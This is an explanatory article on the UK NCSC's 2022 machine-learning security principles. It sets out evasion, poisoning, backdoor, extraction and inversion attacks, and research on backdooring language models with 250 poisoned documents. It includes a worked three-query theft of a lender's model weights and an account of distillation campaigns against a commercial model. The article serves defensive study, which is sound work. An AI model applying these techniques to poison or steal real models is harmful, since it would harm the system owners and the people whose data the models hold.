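# The UK NCSC's 2022 Principles for the Security of Machine Learning

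## What the NCSC published in August 2022, and the attacks it was meant to counter

*Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), set out sixteen recommendations for protecting systems that contain a machine learning (ML) component. ML is the branch of artificial intelligence in which software works out its own rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The NCSC is the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises government departments and industry on cyber security. Slides from the NCSC's *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard* describe it as the national technical authority in that field, and not a policy department or regulator, so the principles are non-binding advice.

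The principles came out as a 43-page document marked version 1, with no named author. The NCSC's data science research lead, who signs as "Kate S", presented them to the public in a blog post of 31 August, *Introducing our new machine learning security principles* (2022). The NCSC addressed the document to anyone who develops, deploys or operates a system with an ML component, including managers who own a risk as well as engineers. UKAuthority, a news site, reported that it was aimed more narrowly at the public sector and large organisations. Few comparable documents existed at the time. In a 2026 interview with Powell, *Securing the age of AI*, an NCSC technical director called the principles one of the world's first pieces of guidance on securing AI.

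In passages that appear in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance*, Kate S explained why ML needs guidance of its own. Software security depends on understanding how a component works. With that understanding, its owner can test it, find its weaknesses, and then fix or accept them. This is harder with a trained model because its logic comes from data, and its developers often cannot tell why it gives a particular answer. Nobody can check it against every possible input, since there may be billions. Some systems also retrain several times a day, and every new version needs a new security assessment.

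This reasoning applies best to large neural networks. Ordinary programs also accept more inputs than anyone can test, but a reviewer can read the source code and reason about the untested inputs. A reviewer can't do this with the numerical weights of a neural network, but can with a small decision tree. The NCSC's advice on choosing a model (principle 2.6) favours simple, readable models where they are adequate.

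### The attacks

*Adversarial machine learning* is the term for attacks that exploit how a model learns or computes. Specialists classify these attacks, like other attacks on computers, by what they damage: the confidentiality of information, the integrity of the system's outputs, or the availability of the service. The NCSC wrote in 2022 that all three kinds of compromise had already occurred in AI systems.

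An *evasion attack* targets integrity. The attacker crafts an input that makes a trained model give a wrong output. Baker Botts' *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a law firm's digest of American government work, gives the usual example of markings on a stop sign that lead a driverless car to read it as a speed limit sign. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) describes much subtler changes to input data, which people cannot perceive but which still change the model's decision.

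In *data poisoning*, an attacker tampers with the training data so that the model misbehaves, for instance by adding abusive language to the conversations a customer-service chatbot learns from. Poisoning can also plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. For example, if an attacker adds photographs of stop signs with a small yellow sticker to a training set and labels them as speed limit signs, the model may read clean stop signs correctly but misread any sign with the sticker.

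Other poisoning attacks target availability. Clifford Chance's *How to attack and defend an AI system* (2024), which uses the categories of the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes poisoning that lowers a model's overall performance from attacks that produce incorrect predictions. Routine accuracy measurements reveal a general decline but can miss a backdoor, because the test data do not contain the trigger. An attacker can also harm availability without altering the training data, by flooding a model with queries until other users cannot reach it.

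Three attacks go after confidentiality:

- *Model extraction* builds a copy of a model from its answers to many queries. A competitor might query a paid fraud-scoring service thousands of times and train its own model on the scores.
- *Model inversion* reconstructs training data from a model's outputs. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* gives the case of an attacker who recovers recognisable images of people from a facial recognition model.
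- *Membership inference* works out whether a particular record was in the training data. If the data came from the patients of an HIV clinic, a "yes" discloses a diagnosis.

An attacker can pursue any of these ends with a *transfer attack*, which is developed on one model and then used on a similar one. If a company adapts a free, widely available image model for its own product, adversaries can practise on the free model, and inputs that fool it may well fool the product too. They can also practise on a copy obtained by extraction, so a theft of information can help them prepare an attack on integrity. Several of the sixteen principles are therefore meant to keep technical details from outsiders, even details that look harmless.

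The line between attacks on machine learning and ordinary computer intrusion is blurred. Someone who breaks into a server and copies the model file gets the same result as model extraction, without any knowledge of machine learning. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* makes the same point about the objectives of ML attacks in general. Definitions therefore differ. The international guidelines of November 2023, in the edition of the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023), extend "adversarial machine learning" to weaknesses in hardware, workflows and supply chains. The standard reference for the vocabulary is NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft successor that concentrates on attacks against agentic systems, which take actions on their own. Comments are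 open until 18 December.

### Red teaming a generic workflow

A red team plays the adversary against its own side's system and reports the weak points to the designers. The NCSC derived its principles by "red teaming" a generic ML workflow. Its authors took the steps through which nearly every model passes and asked at each one how an adversary would attack it. They chose this over the study of one product or one type of attack so that the results would hold for any kind of data, algorithm or setting. (They left out reinforcement learning, whose workflow is different.)

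The NCSC grouped its principles by stage of a model's life, from planning to disposal, because each stage is open to different attacks. For example, if a bank is planning a model to spot fraudulent payments, an attacker can learn from its conference talks which public model it intends to adapt. While the bank gathers data, a bribed contractor can mislabel records, and a tampered software library can enter the training environment. Once the model is running, the attacker can send it queries and study the answers, and if it keeps learning from new payments, he can feed it misleading ones. After the bank retires the model, a forgotten copy may still reveal facts about customers.

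The last column of the table below shows which readers the NCSC's quick reference guide assigns each principle to: P for ML practitioners, D for senior decision makers, and S for IT security professionals.

| Stage | No. | What the principle asks for | Theme | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 1.1 | Teach staff how models fail and how attackers exploit them | Enable your developers | P, D, S |
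| | 1.2 | Plan for the effect on the wider system if the model fails | Design for security | P, S |
| | 1.3 | Weigh what published information gives away | Minimise an adversary's knowledge | P, D, S |
| Requirements and development | 2.1 | Check the design against known ML attacks | Design for security | P, S |
| | 2.2 | Get data and models from trusted sources | Secure your supply chain | P, D, S |
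| | 2.3 | Secure the development and training environment | Secure your infrastructure | D, S |
| | 2.4 | Protect data and models in storage and in transit | Secure your infrastructure | D, S |
| | 2.5 | Record how datasets and models change | Track your assets | P, S |
| | 2.6 | Match the model's complexity to the data and the need | Design for security | P |
| Deployment | 3.1 | Limit access to the model and its processing steps | Secure your infrastructure | S |
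| | 3.2 | Log and monitor users' queries | Design for security | P, D, S |
| | 3.3 | Weigh the detail in outputs against its value to attackers | Minimise an adversary's knowledge | P |
| Operation with continual learning | 4.1 | Know whether the model learns in use, and the risks of that | Design for security | P, S |
| | 4.2 | Test every update as if it were a new model | Track your assets | P |
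| End of life | 5.1 | Archive or destroy models and data safely | Minimise an adversary's knowledge | P, S |
| | 5.2 | Collect lessons and share them | Enable your developers | P, D, S |

Six themes run across the stages, though the NCSC's own list has seven entries because "enable your developers" appears twice. "Design for security" accounts for five of the sixteen principles, and the supply chain for only one. Principles 1.1 and 5.2 are not aimed at a particular attack. They are based on the observation that many ML practitioners do not know the vulnerabilities of the algorithms they use.

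The NCSC explains why each principle exists, what its goals are, and how an organisation could implement it. The implementation guidance is largely links to other guidance, and the NCSC calls it advisory because the field moves fast.

The NCSC's guide to who should read which principles has some odd gaps. It assigns senior decision makers seven principles, but not 1.2, which concerns the harm to the whole organisation, including its reputation, when a model fails. It also assigns them nothing on continual learning, although the first decision there is whether to allow it at all. Practitioners get thirteen principles, but not the two on securing their working environment and the data they handle. An organisation that followed this guide strictly would leave some principles with people poorly placed to act on them.

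### Principles instead of a checklist

The document offers what the NCSC calls context and structure, and the organisation's own staff make the decisions. The NCSC stated that it is not a checklist or a framework for grading systems, so an organisation cannot pass or fail it, and a buyer cannot use it to compare suppliers.

Nigel Cannings, founder of the compliance technology company Intelligent Voice, criticised the principles when they appeared. He told Tech Monitor that they were "vague", with "much borrowed from conventional software cybersecurity", and that they gave a general direction more than a detailed plan. He did not think they were wrong, but said that "more detail could have been provided to communicate the risks".

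The criticism that the principles borrow from ordinary software security is accurate but not serious. The NCSC concedes in principle 2.4 that the ways to protect stored data are not unique to ML, and it wanted readers to use the whole document alongside normal software security practice. *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, from its American counterpart CISA, likewise urges AI engineers to start with existing security practices and add to them where AI differs. The NCSC technical director whom Powell interviewed said that most recent incidents labelled "AI supply chain attack" had been very traditional software compromises. She works for the agency that wrote the principles, and she gave no figures, but if she is right, a document that dealt only with exotic attacks on models would have missed most of those incidents. Some of the sixteen principles,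 such as the advice on matching a model's complexity to its data, also have no obvious counterpart in ordinary software security.

The more serious criticism is that the principles are vague. The NCSC gave two reasons in the document for stopping short of firm instructions. Many of the defences that researchers had proposed were "imperfect, or untested outside of the research domain", and putting them on a checklist would have meant vouching for them. The NCSC also wanted controls to be proportionate to risk. The people who label training images for a driverless car may need vetting that would be excessive in a university laboratory, so a uniform list would be too lax for the carmaker or too strict for the laboratory. Kate S added in her launch post, which UKAuthority quoted, that failing to introduce ML where it is appropriate can also carry wider risks.

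The claim about untested defences has held up. In 2026 the NCSC published a paper on adversarial attacks. According to Digital Watch's summary, *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*, standard security controls remain the foundation, but weaknesses specific to ML often need dedicated defences that are neither mature nor widely used. That is close to the NCSC's 2022 position, despite four more years of research. Because the NCSC is confirming its own earlier judgement, this is weaker evidence than an outside trial of the defences would be, though the agency would have had every reason to recommend working defences if it had them.

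The same paper also gives Cannings some support. It sorts attacks into seven classes. Characterisation and inversion concern what an attacker can learn about a model or its training data. Poisoned data and malicious training corrupt the model while it is being made. The other three are tampering with the inputs, tampering with the model's files, and attacking the hardware that runs it.

A table then links each class to one or more of eight attacker goals, including reconnaissance, wasting the owner's resources, embedding hidden behaviour and gaining access to the wider system. The Digital Watch summary adds that the NCSC wants more research on malicious training and on hardware attacks, the latter of which it did not name in 2022. The table gives readers a starting point for understanding what could happen to a system and what an attacker would gain. Such a table can be written before defences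 are mature, so although their immaturity in 2022 was a good reason not to prescribe techniques, it did not justify saying little about which attacks were likely or damaging.

This gap matters more because organisations have to estimate their risk to apply the principles in proportion to it, and the NCSC did not rank the attacks by likelihood or impact. Red teaming a generic workflow, with no particular owner or attacker, could show where an attack is possible but little else. The NCSC left the estimate to "suitably qualified and experienced staff", although it warned in principle 1.1 that many practitioners do not know about these vulnerabilities. For details of the attacks, it referred them to a Microsoft blog post on the ways ML fails and to ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques and case studies kept by the American research organisation MITRE.

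## The principles for planning and building a model

Nine of the sixteen principles apply before a model goes into use. A weakness introduced during planning or training can remain in the system for as long as it is used, so the NCSC wanted teams to deal with it while changes were still easy to make.

### What developers know about the attacks

Under principle 1.1, everyone on an ML project should know how models fail, including people who build models with low-code tools and do not think of themselves as programmers. A developer who has never heard of data poisoning, for example, will not check for it. The main measures are training, security reviews throughout development, and clear accountability for security tasks.

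In 2022 the NCSC justified this by citing unnamed "studies". Its May 2024 revision, *Machine learning principles*, links to a survey by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. The revision credits the survey to Cornell University, but none of the five authors gave Cornell as their institution. Cornell ran the preprint server where they had posted the survey.

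Grosse and colleagues asked 139 people 32 questions in an anonymous online form. They recruited from their own contacts and from online communities for ML practitioners, and the largest groups were ML engineers, ML researchers and data scientists. When asked which fields they knew, 82% named ML, 34.5% security and 28.7% adversarial machine learning. So 99 of the 139 did not claim to know about the attacks the principles are meant to counter.

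Nobody tested the respondents' knowledge, and the true share who understand the attacks may be lower. One of the communities was for users of a toolbox that tests models against attacks. Nine people who looked at the form declined to fill it in, some because they felt they knew too little. The survey also included an invented attack, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the finished model. Respondents rated it well below the real attacks, but some still reported high concern.

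It is less certain that training fixes the problem. Respondents who knew about adversarial machine learning reported more defences at their organisations, but they may have learned about the attacks because they worked somewhere with defences. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), a follow-up survey, covered practical matters such as who can access a model and where its data come from. Knowledge of AI security made no difference to the resulting threat models. Developers often do not decide these matters, so training them will not help much unless managers act on what developers report.

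### Planning for failure

Under principle 1.2, a team assumes that some attacks will succeed and designs the rest of the system to limit the damage. It works out what would happen if the model's error rate suddenly rose, and how anyone would notice, since the model's output can't be relied on to reveal its errors. The main measure is a set of rules outside the model. For example, a bank could hold every transfer above £10,000 to a new account for a human check, even if the fraud model rates it as safe. The NCSC acknowledges that such rules can reduce the benefit of using ML, because they override good decisions as well as bad ones.

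Principle 2.1 covers writing security into the requirements. The NCSC gives the example of a system that accepts uncontrolled inputs and whose errors would be catastrophic. Its requirements could include *adversarial training*, in which developers train the model on attack inputs with the correct labels. Before writing code, the team can examine its flow diagrams as an attacker would. Later it can run automated attack tools, and it should hold a formal security review before release.

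### Withholding information

Attackers often begin with reconnaissance, and principle 1.3 is meant to stop organisations from disclosing information that helps them do it. The NCSC's main example is naming the open model a product is based on, which helps an attacker prepare a transfer attack.

Suppose a company announces that its photo-screening service is a fine-tuned version of a particular free image model. *Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. An attacker can download the free model and alter a photograph in tiny steps, each chosen to push the model's internal representation of it further from that of the original photograph. Fine-tuning usually preserves much of how the original model represents images, so the altered photograph may fool the company's service even though the attacker has never sent it a query.

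*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack that used only the parent model on 352 image classifiers tuned from 21 families of public models. The attack did better than a strong attack that queries the target, and came close to attacks with full access to it. Having the parent's weights was about as useful as knowing everything else about how the target was made. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) similarly reports that, for models that read brain signals, keeping the tuned model private did not necessarily stop attacks built on its public parent. So if a company withholds only one detail, the parent's name is a good choice.

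Relying on a secret design goes against an old security rule. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The owner of a leaked key can replace it in minutes, but a company has to rebuild its product to replace a parent model.

The parent's name is also hard to keep secret. *Stemma* (2026) presents a way to test whether a language model descends from a given parent, using only the model's answers. Some attackers don't need the name. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors of faked faces, altered images to fool each one, and tested those images on the others. Using a detector with the target's architecture raised the success rate by about 22 percentage points under one attack method, and using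 one with the same type of pre-training raised it by about 21 points under another. The average success rate across all the other detectors was only 7% or 20%, depending on the method.

Mamede and colleagues then gave the attacker many attempts. They counted an attack as successful if any version of the image fooled the target, excluding versions made on detectors that shared the target's architecture or all of its training data. The success rate rose to 64%. This is an upper bound because a real attacker would not know in advance which version works, but someone who can upload dozens of versions could get close to it.

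Keeping the parent model's name secret therefore makes an attack harder but does not prevent it. This secrecy is compatible with Kerckhoffs's rule if the company would still accept the risk if the name became public. The company can assess that risk by attacking its own product with images made using the parent model.

The NCSC also says that sharing designs and research findings can benefit all ML users, and that responsible disclosure after an attack is likely to improve security across the industry. It recommends balancing the reason for sharing (marketing, publication or better security practice) against the need to protect core details of the system, its development and the model. Before publication, reviewers would compare the information with known attacks and the system's own weaknesses, and consider who benefits. They should check marketing material and privacy policies as well as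 research papers, and consider whether a research model might later go into a product.

This test works well in easy cases. A press release loses little by leaving out the parent's name, and a paper about a new attack can help other developers without describing the company's product in detail. In harder cases, the company is likely to choose secrecy, because it bears the risk of publishing while others get most of the benefit. Customers need to know how a model was made to judge whether to trust it, but a supplier can tell them in confidence.

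### Data, suppliers and records

Principle 2.2 is based on the threat that whoever creates and labels the training data can influence what the model does. Its goal is a supply chain that the team understands and has reason to trust. The NCSC advises teams to check their suppliers' security and to tell suppliers what standard is expected. If no trusted source exists, it prefers a small dataset or synthetic data to data from an untrusted source.

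Labellers can be an insider threat. One respondent to the survey by Grosse and colleagues reported that a partner's employees felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the labelling. The NCSC suggests vetting labellers proportionately, giving each item to several labellers and flagging disagreements, and splitting the dataset so that no labeller has access to much of it. For bought datasets, it suggests auditing labels at random.

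A random audit measures the error rate but may not detect sabotage. Suppose a saboteur has mislabelled 250 images in a set of 100,000, and honest labellers get 2% wrong. An auditor who checks 1,000 images will find about 20 honest mistakes and two or three malicious ones, and will probably notice nothing unusual.

Principle 2.5 covers records. Datasets and models change all the time, and without records nobody can tell a malicious change from a legitimate update. The NCSC recommends these measures:

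- *Version control* software records who changed what and when, lets a colleague review a change first, and lets the team return to an earlier version after an attack.
- A *hash* is a short code computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the code, so a recipient can check that the file is the one the supplier sent, provided the hash itself comes from a trustworthy place.
- A *model card* is a standard description of a model. For security, it should list the training dataset, a contact person, the intended use and limits, the hashes, and how to destroy the model at the end of its life.

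None of these can show that the original data were clean. Methods for finding poisoned data exist, but the NCSC suggests them only "as a last resort", because most of the testing has been academic. *Fine-Pruning* (2018), an early example, shows why the NCSC was cautious. It describes a defence that removes the neurons that clean inputs activate least, since a backdoor may be using them. The defence greatly weakened backdoors in face, speech and traffic sign recognition with little loss of accuracy, but the paper also describes an improved attack for an adversary who expects the pruning.

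Research since then has made poisoning look easier. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured how many poisoned documents an attacker needs to plant a backdoor. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. If an ordinary document has about 1,000 tokens (word fragments), an auditor who read 10,000 documents at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the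 250.

The backdoor in the experiment was simple, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive the safety training that developers apply before release. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. The result still affects how to apply the NCSC's advice on labellers, because if the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, limiting each labeller to 1% of a dataset gives little protection when 1% is a thousand items.

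Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 tampered examples meant to make it answer in German whenever a certain name appeared. These examples alone had no effect. When the researchers added 100,000 clean examples of the same task, the model answered in German on 72% of prompts containing the name. They attribute this to the name and the task always occurring together in the tampered data, which gives the model little reason to connect the behaviour with the name. In their account, the clean examples contain the task without the name, and this contrast lets the model learn the connection.

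No training example contained a German word, so reading the data would not have exposed the attack. A trial run on the tampered dataset alone would not have exposed it either. Clarke and colleagues mostly fine-tuned two small language models on data they had built for the experiments, and how often this could happen in practice is still unknown. Still, checking each purchased dataset separately is not enough. A team also has to test the model trained on the combined data, and it should record which datasets went into each model.

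Both studies support the NCSC's advice to prefer trusted sources over detection. But this advice is hard to follow for large language models, because nobody can vouch for text collected from the whole public web. A company that adapts such a model has to accept this risk from the supplier, and its best protection may be the rules outside the model that principle 1.2 recommends.

Principles 2.3 and 2.4 are closer to ordinary computer security. The training environment is an attractive target because it contains both valuable data and outside software. The NCSC advises teams to restrict and log access, keep systems up to date, and watch for published flaws in the software libraries they use. An attacker can also learn a model's design from a poorly protected research environment, then build a copy to practise attacks on. Measures for protecting stored data and models include encryption, multi-factor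 authentication and, where necessary, a rule that two people must approve an action. These measures also help against accidents, such as a damaged data file, which may make the model worse without causing an error message.

### Model capacity

A model's *capacity* is how complicated a pattern it can express. It depends on the type of model and, for many types, on the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. In principle 2.6, the NCSC warns that a model with too little capacity performs poorly and is easier to trick in unusual cases. It also warns that a model with too much capacity relative to its training data may behave unreliably on inputs unlike that data, and gives attackers room to hide malware.

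A model should be no more complex than the task and the data justify. The NCSC tells teams to start with simple, interpretable models such as decision trees, to compare several types on robustness as well as accuracy, and to choose a neural network only if they can justify it. People who can follow how a model reaches its outputs can more easily spot odd behaviour and see where outside rules are needed. If a complex model is unavoidable, the team can add a check that flags inputs unlike the training data. It can also prune the model, though this often reduces performance.

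The NCSC gives rules of thumb for judging whether a dataset is big enough. For regression, which predicts a number or a probability from a set of variables, it recommends ten cases per "prediction". The rule is usually stated as ten cases per predictor, so a model with 20 predictors needs about 200 cases. If the outcome is rare, statisticians count only the rare cases. For example, if 2% of payments are fraudulent, the model needs about 10,000 payments to include 200 frauds. For images, the rule is 1,000 per class, so a system that recognises 40 road signs needs 40,000 photographs. For other classification tasks, a team can train on increasing amounts of data and check whether the error is still falling.

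These rules are less useful to a team that adapts a large pre-trained model. Suppose a manufacturer wants to recognise ten kinds of fault with an image model of 300 million parameters. The image rule calls for 10,000 photographs, which would leave 30,000 parameters for each photograph. Because the model did most of its learning on other images, this ratio is a misleading sign of excess capacity. The NCSC lists transfer learning, which includes this kind of adaptation, as a remedy for a shortage of data.

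The team can still follow part of the advice by checking whether a simpler model would do, picking the smallest parent model that meets its needs, and flagging unfamiliar inputs. Training only the last layer leaves far fewer parameters to fit, but the product still contains all 300 million. The resulting model also stays closer to the public parent, which probably makes a transfer attack easier.

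#### Bubeck and Sellke's theorem

There is a more basic objection to keeping models small. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting data robustly can take far more parameters than fitting it at all. They measure robustness by the *Lipschitz constant* L, the fastest rate at which a model's output can change as its input changes. If L is small, a tiny change to an image can't change the output much. For n training examples that vary in d dimensions, and a model with p parameters, they showed that a model that fits the data closely must have, roughly,

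L ≥ √(nd/p).

The proof uses the fact that, in many dimensions, a smooth function has nearly the same value almost everywhere, so it is unlikely to match labels that contain random noise. The chance that one function matches all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions. For at least one of them to fit, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the formula.

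Suppose the factory's 10,000 photographs vary in 100 dimensions. If the model has 10,000 parameters, about enough to fit the data, L is at least 10. For L to be as low as 1, the model needs a million parameters, which is a hundred times too many by the classical rule of one parameter per example.

Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust model for ImageNet, a standard collection of 14 million images, would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The networks researchers had trained for robustness on it had at most about a billion. Bubeck and Sellke called such estimates "highly speculative", partly because nobody knows the value of d for real images. Their theorem also assumes noisy labels and a model that fits part of the noise, so a team can avoid the bound by stopping training earlier. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) relaxes some of the other assumptions, proving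 versions for models with several outputs and for examples that depend on one another.

The theorem gives a minimum, and a large model can still be fragile. As *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) puts it, the result predicts only the "potential existence" of a robust model at that size. Experiments are mixed in the way this would suggest:

- *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that each tenfold increase in the size of vision models cut the attack success rate by about 13 percentage points. However, that average includes random distortions and obstructed images, which are weaker tests than an attack designed for the model.
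- In *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), breaking the larger language models took up to 20 times as much computing, but the attacks succeeded about as often in the end.
- *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared three sizes of a model that scores text. The middle one was generally the most robust, and one type of attack worked better as size increased.

Size seems to help most when developers also train for robustness. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) found that with each tenfold increase in size, text classifiers needed about 60% fewer adversarial training examples to reach a set level of robustness, although each round of training took more computing. A team that follows principle 2.1 and requires adversarial training may therefore have good reason to choose a bigger model than principle 2.6 seems to recommend.

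The other arguments for limiting capacity do not depend on robustness. One, which the NCSC added in 2024, is that a model with spare capacity is more likely to memorise its training data. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, and reports that they memorise until this capacity is full. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters could store about 450 megabytes. Ten thousand patient letters of three kilobytes each come to 30 megabytes, so a model of that size trained only on the letters would have room for all of them. This is a strong reason to prefer a smaller model for confidential data, or at least to test whether the data can be extracted from the model.

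The malware argument is weaker. *EvilModel* (2021) showed that large networks contain redundant neurons whose values an attacker can replace with malicious code. *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (2023) cites a case where hiding 36.9 megabytes of malware in a model reduced its accuracy by only about 1%. But the hidden code does nothing until another program extracts and runs it, and an attacker who can plant that program has already got past other defences. A smaller model leaves less room for the code, but getting the model file from a trusted source and checking its hash addresses the threat more directly.

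## The principles for a model in use and at the end of its life

Once a model is in use, outsiders can send it inputs and study its outputs, and the more they already know about the model, the better their attacks get. In principle 3.1, the NCSC places this knowledge on a scale from the *opaque box*, where an attacker can only send queries and see the model's decisions, to the *transparent box*, where the attacker has the architecture and all the weights. (The NCSC renamed these "closed box" and "open box" in 2024.) With a transparent box, attackers can calculate how each small change to an input would alter the output, and perfect an evasion attack on their own computers. With an opaque box, they have to work by trial and error, and their attempts leave traces in the owner's logs.

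Small leaks can teach an attacker more about a model. The NCSC gives the example of a web page that resizes users' images to the dimensions the model requires. Anyone who inspects the page learns the shape of the model's input, which helps them narrow down its possible designs. The NCSC advises owners to protect these processing steps as well as the model, and to return only the output that users need.

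A model that ships inside many products is especially exposed. If a manufacturer puts the same model in a million doorbell cameras, an attacker can buy one, take it apart and try to read out the weights. An attack developed on this copy should work on all the others. The NCSC refers manufacturers to security guidance for their type of hardware, but someone who owns a device can work on it for as long as they like. A manufacturer would do well to assume that the weights will eventually leak, and to use rules outside the model to control anything dangerous.

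### What the outputs give away

Principle 3.3 concerns attackers who have no access except through queries. Suppose a lender uses a *logistic regression*, a simple model that turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. The inputs are income (x₁) and debt (x₂), each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the output is the probability p that the applicant will repay:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)).

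An attacker wants the two weights, w₁ and w₂, and the bias, b. Taking the log-odds of the score, ln(p/(1 − p)), removes the curve and leaves the weighted sum, so each exact score gives him one linear equation. Three queries are enough:

| Income, debt | Score | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.6225 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 0.9241 | 2.5 | w₁ + b = 2.5 |
| 0, 1 | 0.0759 | −2.5 | w₂ + b = −2.5 |

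The weights are therefore 2 and −3, and the attacker, who could at first see only the model's outputs, now knows how it computes them. If the lender rounds its scores to whole percentages, the same queries still give him estimates of 1.95 and −2.93. Rounding to the nearest 10% hides the weights better, since w₁ could then be anything from about 1.1 to 2.7, although further queries would narrow the range.

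If the lender returns only "yes" or "no", the three answers reveal very little, and the attacker has to search for the boundary between yes and no. With income at 0, he finds that the answer is yes at zero debt and no at maximum debt, tries the midpoint, and keeps halving the gap. Ten halvings locate the boundary to within a thousandth. A second search with income at 1 gives him another point, and the line through both points reproduces nearly all the lender's decisions, after about 24 queries in total. He still can't recover the actual weights, because doubling both weights and the bias would leave every decision the same.

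The three-query attack comes from *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), in which Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues showed that it takes d + 1 queries to copy a logistic regression with d inputs. They needed 41 queries on average to copy models trained on public datasets, and the copies made the same decisions as the originals on every input tested. They also copied a handwritten-digit model that they had set up on Amazon's prediction service. This took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost seven cents.

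They then tried the attack without confidence scores. For logistic regressions with two classes, the most effective method needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as with scores. Another method needed only 827, and its copy matched the original model on more than 99% of inputs. For small neural networks, they reached about 99% agreement with 108,200 queries. Rounding scores to four or five decimal places did not protect models with several classes. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it was still far more effective than one using labels alone.

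So withholding the scores makes copying more expensive, but it may still cost very little. At Amazon's 2016 prices, 2,050 queries cost about 20 cents and 108,200 cost about $11.

A copy can also expose the people in the training data. Tramèr and colleagues used a face recognition model trained on photographs of 40 people. Reconstructing all 40 faces by querying the model directly would have taken around 800,000 queries. They copied the model with 41,216 queries, ran the inversion attack on the copy, and recovered all the faces.

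This protection also makes the model less useful to honest users, who often need detail to notice that something is wrong. A doctor who sees only "benign" can't tell whether the model's confidence was 51% or 99%. The NCSC recommends giving different roles different levels of detail. An ordinary user might get a classification, while the engineer who services the system sees the full scores. For users who need to check the model but are not fully trusted, the NCSC suggests a chart on a dashboard, which a person can read easily but a program cannot query thousands of times. Varying detail by role works well in a hospital, where the people who need the detail are staff, but less well for a lender whose customers want to know how close they came to approval, because any of them could be the attacker.

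### Monitoring queries

Principle 3.2 is meant to catch the attacks that these restrictions do not prevent. The NCSC wants owners to record the content, timing and frequency of queries, and to decide in advance what normal inputs look like. For example, loan applications from real customers cluster around ordinary incomes and debts, while someone searching for the boundary between approval and refusal sends many applications close to it. Someone preparing an evasion attack may send the same photograph hundreds of times with tiny changes. Inversion and membership inference also tend to need many queries, often sent much faster than a typical user would send them.

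When the system flags unusual behaviour, it can *throttle* the user, limiting how many queries he can send, or process inputs in a way that disrupts the attack. A person should then judge whether the user was malicious and whether the model responded correctly. The logs also help investigators if the attack is only discovered later. However, logging reduces users' privacy, since queries may contain medical or financial details that reviewers will read, and the log itself is another store of data to protect.

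How well throttling works depends on how many queries an attack needs. A limit of 100 queries a day per account would not hinder an attacker who needs 41. It would delay one who needs 108,200 by almost three years, but with 1,000 accounts that attacker would finish in two days.

Companies now copy rivals' models by training their own on the outputs, a technique called *distillation*. The new model imitates the original's abilities without reproducing its weights. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude for this purpose.

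The total averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could easily reach. Individual prompts looked harmless too. Anthropic recognised the campaigns by comparing accounts and finding variations of the same prompt, shared payment methods or coordinated timing. When it banned an account, another replaced it. One network that resold access ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, but that campaign accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges.

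The case supports the NCSC's advice to log both content and metadata, since Anthropic needed both to find the campaigns. But watching for unusually fast users would have missed much of this traffic, and identifying the culprits did not stop them. Even a company that links all its accounts may see only part of a campaign. In a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) warn that the copiers spread their work across several providers and automatically switch routes when they are blocked. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, adds that copiers can also buy conversations from third parties, which is harder to stop. If those conversations come from genuine customers, the logs may contain nothing suspicious.

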